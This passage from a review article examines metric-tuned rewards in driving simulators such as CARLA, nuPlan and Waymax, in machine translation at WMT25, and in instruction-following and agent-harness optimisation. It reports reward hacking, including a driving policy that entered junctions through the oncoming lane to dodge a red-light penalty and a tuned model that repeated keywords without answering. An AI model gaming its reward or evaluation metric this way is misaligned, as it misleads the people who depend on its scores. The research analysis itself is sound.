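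Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of these problems. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a component that keeps several interpretations of a traffic scene and updates their probabilities as new images arrive. PDMS rose from 78.2 to 81.0, and the Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 68.5 to 81.4. The car became slower by Bench2Drive's efficiency measure, which fell from 135 to 115, so a higher Driving Score does not always require faster progress. The experiment shows that a better method can transfer between benchmarks, but it changed the model's reasoning rather than its reward.

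### The Tartu policies

In a University of Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues examined individual failures after transfer. They trained two small networks by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system in a real car. Their reward was similar to GIGAFLOW's and did not copy the metrics of CARLA or Waymax. The better network scored 23 on CARLA's original longest6 routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 92, and 96.4 on Waymax, where GIGAFLOW scored 99.2.

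Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of many failures and suggested causes. These causes include all four changes between benchmarks, along with a flaw in the reward:

| Problem in CARLA | Likely cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of inspected red-light violations | CARLA can penalise a car that crossed the stop line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction | metric |
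| The other 16% | The policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane | loophole in the reward |
| Passing stop signs without stopping | The reward had no penalty for this | metric |
| Stopping in the middle of tight turns | The policy had not trained on CARLA's maps | scenario mix |
| Both cars stopping when they meet head-on | CARLA's car did nothing to resolve the situation | traffic behaviour |
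| Steering too much or too little in early tests | CARLA's car responds differently to controls | vehicle physics |

The steering problem was solved by varying the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy the values. Before this change, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA. The cause was vehicle physics, but a researcher who saw only the early Driving Scores might have blamed the reward.

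The loophole at traffic lights is a clear case of reward hacking. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the policy only for crossing that line, so the policy learned to enter through the oncoming lane. This isn't a transfer failure, because the problem arose during training, but testing on a benchmark with a different red-light rule revealed it. If a benchmark's own metric used the same line, a reward copied from it would have the same loophole, and the score would not reveal it. Such a loophole doesn't always lead to this behaviour. GIGAFLOW had few violations, although as far as Sisask and colleagues know, it handled traffic lights in a very similar way.

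The stop-sign failures also vary in seriousness. In 62% of the 117 violations reviewed, the car had no need to interact with another vehicle. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. Only 14% were dangerous. On Waymax, 20% of the 56 failures inspected began when another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the policy's car, and no reward could prevent those failures.

The gap to GIGAFLOW doesn't show how much tuning hurt performance either, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with about 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. They also trained on one city's map and not on CARLA's. Retraining the Tartu networks with a red-light penalty that covers the whole junction, and changing nothing else, would show how much the loophole contributed.

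### What a paper should report

A paper that presents a metric-tuned reward can make its effect measurable with five pieces of information:

- Scores for both the tuned and the general-purpose reward on the benchmark that supplied the weights. The full formulas should include the rules for ending an episode and any survival bonus.
- Results after equal numbers of training steps, with the same network, mini-batch size and starting policy. If the tuned policy trains for longer to reach a record score, the general-purpose policy needs a run of the same length.
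- The average and spread over several training runs per reward, ideally five or more. Repeated tests of one trained network measure something else, because they leave out the luck of training.
- Every sub-score, with the number of failed scenes for pass-or-fail terms. Important behaviour that the metric omits, such as running red lights or peak jerk, needs its own figures.
- Results for both rewards on a second benchmark, preferably one with a different metric. The researchers should fix the reward weights and the route information before the test, and state whether they retrained the policy or ran the same network. They should also give the number of scenes, since on a benchmark as small as InterPlan a one-point difference can come from a single scene.

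## Tuning to one metric in translation and language models

Anyone who reads both languages can grade a translation independently of its automatic score, which gives translation researchers a second check that driving benchmarks usually lack. For language models, researchers can write new tasks and test whether gains on the old ones extend to them. Both methods let researchers see more directly what is lost by tuning to a metric.

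### From word overlap to learned metrics

For many years the standard translation metric was BLEU, which counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference. If the reference is "The meeting starts at noon", the incorrect translation "The meeting starts at midnight" shares four of its five words, while the correct translation "The meeting begins at midday" shares only three.

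Translation models normally learn by predicting the next word of a reference translation, which optimizes a metric like BLEU only indirectly. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) instead used reinforcement learning with a variant of BLEU as the reward. This raised BLEU scores but did not improve human ratings.

Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They can treat "noon" and "midday" as equivalent, but training a model to score well on them can expose their mistakes. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues trained translation models on such metrics and found outputs that one metric, BLEURT, rated highly whatever the source text was.

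### Human rankings at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest with both automatic and human scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, including commercial language models that the organisers added. Human annotators judged about 18 systems in each of 16 language pairs. In most pairs, they marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

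The WMT25 organisers had tried to make the automatic ranking hard to exploit. For most languages, they averaged five metrics (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Three were networks trained on human ratings (CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX), and two were general language models prompted to act as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A).

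One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had trained with GRPO on a larger version of XCOMET and on a similar prompted judge that used a different language model. It came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 pairs. By human score, it came first among the machines in only one of those 15, English to Korean, and its median place was fourth. These are some of its results:

| Language pair | Shy's human score | Best machine's human score | Shy's place among machines |
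|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 3 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4 |
| Czech to German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 13 |

The automatic ranking clearly overrated Shy, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training signal may be the reason. But Shy was still a good system. With only 7 billion parameters, it was the best entry in the category for small, openly trained models in ten language pairs. A researcher who rechecked 40 English–Serbian documents in nine versions found 15 error-free passages, of which seven came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, five from Shy and three from the human translator.

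These results don't show whether training on the metrics made Shy's translations better or worse, because nobody judged a version without that training. The closest before-and-after comparison is between Command A and CommandA-WMT, a contest entry of the same size that appears to be an adapted version of the same model. In the eight language pairs where annotators judged both, CommandA-WMT had the better automatic rank in all eight and the better human score in six. Its human score was slightly lower from Czech to German (85.6 against 86.8) and far lower in Egyptian Arabic (34.6 against 74.0). It's unclear how much the adaptation relied on automatic metrics, but the comparison shows that a higher automatic rank can come with better translations in most languages and a severe failure in one.

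### Why averaging five metrics wasn't enough

Comparing Shy with Gemini, the best system overall by human judgement, shows which metrics were misleading. Higher numbers are better in every row, including the negative ones:

| Judge | English to Czech: Shy / Gemini | English to Egyptian Arabic: Shy / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 / 0.633 | 0.658 / 0.552 |
| XCOMET | 0.639 / 0.574 | 0.388 / 0.267 |
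| MetricX | −5.5 / −6.2 | −5.7 / −7.6 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 / 83.8 | 76.3 / 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 / 91.5 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Human annotators | 87.1 / 88.7 | 3.2 / 60.6 |

In both pairs, the three trained metrics and the average ranked Shy first, while the two language models gave the same ranking as the humans. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that learned metrics tend to correlate with one another, so adding more of them does little to cancel a shared error. They also note that some teams had used the prompted judge directly as a reward.

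The error in Egyptian Arabic probably concerns the dialect. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian. A metric can't penalise this if it isn't given the name of the target language. The prompt for the two language-model judges did name the language. GPT-4.1's top five systems were also the annotators' top five machine systems, although GPT-4.1 was one of them and so was scoring its own output. Command A received the same kind of prompt but gave its top score to Algharb, which got 3.2 from the annotators. A second judge therefore helps only if it can detect the error.

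Human scores also have weaknesses. Where several annotators scored the same passages, the correlation between them was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, so small differences in human scores for those last two languages mean little. The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would judge, so a system that people would have rated highly but the metrics ranked low could have been left out of the human evaluation.

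WMT ran another human evaluation in 2026. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, which is enough data to repeat these comparisons.

### New instructions for language models

Users may ask a language model for an answer of at most 100 words, or one that mentions a certain keyword three times. A short program can check whether an answer follows such instructions, so they are convenient as a benchmark and as a reward. The best-known benchmark of this kind, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and combines them with 300 user requests to form IFBench.

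Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because they deliberately made IFBench's instructions challenging, so a model that had never seen either set might also do worse on IFBench.

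Their training experiments are more informative, because they compare the same model before and after tuning. They started with Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used GRPO with a reward for each instruction that the answer followed. The training set combined IFEval's 25 types with 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, served as a separate check:

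| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for following instructions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Same reward plus a general reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Tuning improved how well the model followed both familiar and new instructions, but general quality fell by 12 points. Scores fell by only 1.1 points on a mathematics test and 2.3 on a general knowledge test, so the damage was mainly to how well the model answered open requests. In one example, a user asked by how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required the answer to include certain keywords and highlight at least six sections. The tuned model kept repeating the keywords in bold without solving the problem.

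Pyatkin and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was more variety in training. With the 29 additional types already included, adding more of IFEval's own types mainly helped on IFEval and had less effect on IFBench. Putting several instructions in one request improved both scores, and up to five or six worked better than three, even though the test requests contained three at most. Varying the numbers in the instructions also helped. For example, when the test set limits of 1 to 20 sentences and training used only limits of 20 to 40, the model did worse than when both used the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as using the same range, and often better.

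The second remedy, in the last row of the table, was a general reward model, a network that scores how good an answer is overall. For an answer that follows a single instruction worth one point, the combined reward is

- 2 if the general score is above a threshold,
- 0.5 if it isn't.

An answer that breaks the instruction gets 0. Training with this formula recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2, but kept only 5 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. A useless answer that follows the instruction still scores higher than a good answer that breaks it. A multiplier like those in nuPlan's score would give the useless answer 0. The runs may also have differed in length, since the combined run stopped after 1,100 steps and a typical run took 2,000.

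### New tasks for agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. Its behaviour depends partly on its harness: the prompt, the tool definitions and the code around the model. An optimiser can rewrite the harness, test it on a set of tasks and keep the changes that raise the score, much as an outer-loop search does with a reward function.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared three agent optimisers on difficult tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. GEPA rewrites the prompt, and Meta Harness rewrites the code. RELAI-VCL, from the researchers' own company, can change either but rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

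All three started from the same agent, built on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve it on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks and tested the agents without further changes. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks. In each test, the agent attempted every task twice. The third column below follows from subtracting the successes on the first 12 tasks from the total:

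| Agent | First 12 tasks | All 22, before second round | Ten new tasks alone | All 22, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA's agent improved on the first tasks but did worse than the original agent on the ten new ones. It succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on the new tasks and the original succeeded in 10, but that difference is only about one standard error. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and most of the new text was lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness instead made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished.

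Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against breaking solved tasks. The rule may help, but Meta Harness succeeded in 14 attempts at the new tasks without it, against 13 for RELAI-VCL. RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the harness than either rival, which could also explain its success. The paper doesn't report a test of RELAI-VCL with the rule switched off, which would separate the two explanations. The clearest difference came in the second round, when RELAI-VCL gained two successful attempts out of 44 and Meta Harness lost four.

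### What carries over to simulators

Regrading the same translations is like scoring the same drives with a different formula, because only the scoring changes. IFBench and the new Terminal-Bench tasks are closer to InterPlan, where the situations change too. Neither translation nor language-model research has an equivalent of moving from nuPlan to CARLA, so the size of a loss in these fields, such as the 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, can't predict how many points a driving policy would lose.

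Translation systems and language models can also produce sensible text before they are tuned to a metric, so these studies can't show whether a metric-based reward would teach a policy to drive from scratch. The studies are more relevant to NAVSIM planners that learn by imitation first and then train on the score.

Learned metrics can be wrong about almost any sentence, whereas nuPlan computes its score from exact positions, so there are no neural network errors to exploit. Planners that use a learned scorer are a closer parallel to BLEURT's universal translations. CLOVER's score, for example, collapsed when its path generator and scorer trained together instead of in turn. The greater risk with nuPlan's formula is that it omits something, such as red lights, which resembles the missing dialect check in Egyptian Arabic.

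Averaging metrics would do little to fix such omissions if the metrics share them. For example, nuPlan's closed-loop score and NAVSIM's PDMS both leave out traffic lights. CARLA's Driving Score would be a better second metric for red lights, and EPDMS would be better for consistency between plans.

People could also grade driving directly. The Val14 scenes last less than five hours in total, so annotators could watch the general-purpose and tuned versions of CaRL without knowing which was which. They could notice red-light violations, odd lane positions and abrupt braking that a pass-or-fail comfort test misses. They couldn't judge how often a policy crashes in rare situations, because that would take far more driving than anyone could watch.

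RELAI-VCL's rule would be harder to apply to driving. Retraining a driving policy changes its behaviour everywhere, so even a much better policy would probably fail a few scenes that the old one passed, and a strict rule would reject it. The rule suits changes that don't alter the trained network, such as choosing reward weights at test time or editing a rule-based planner.
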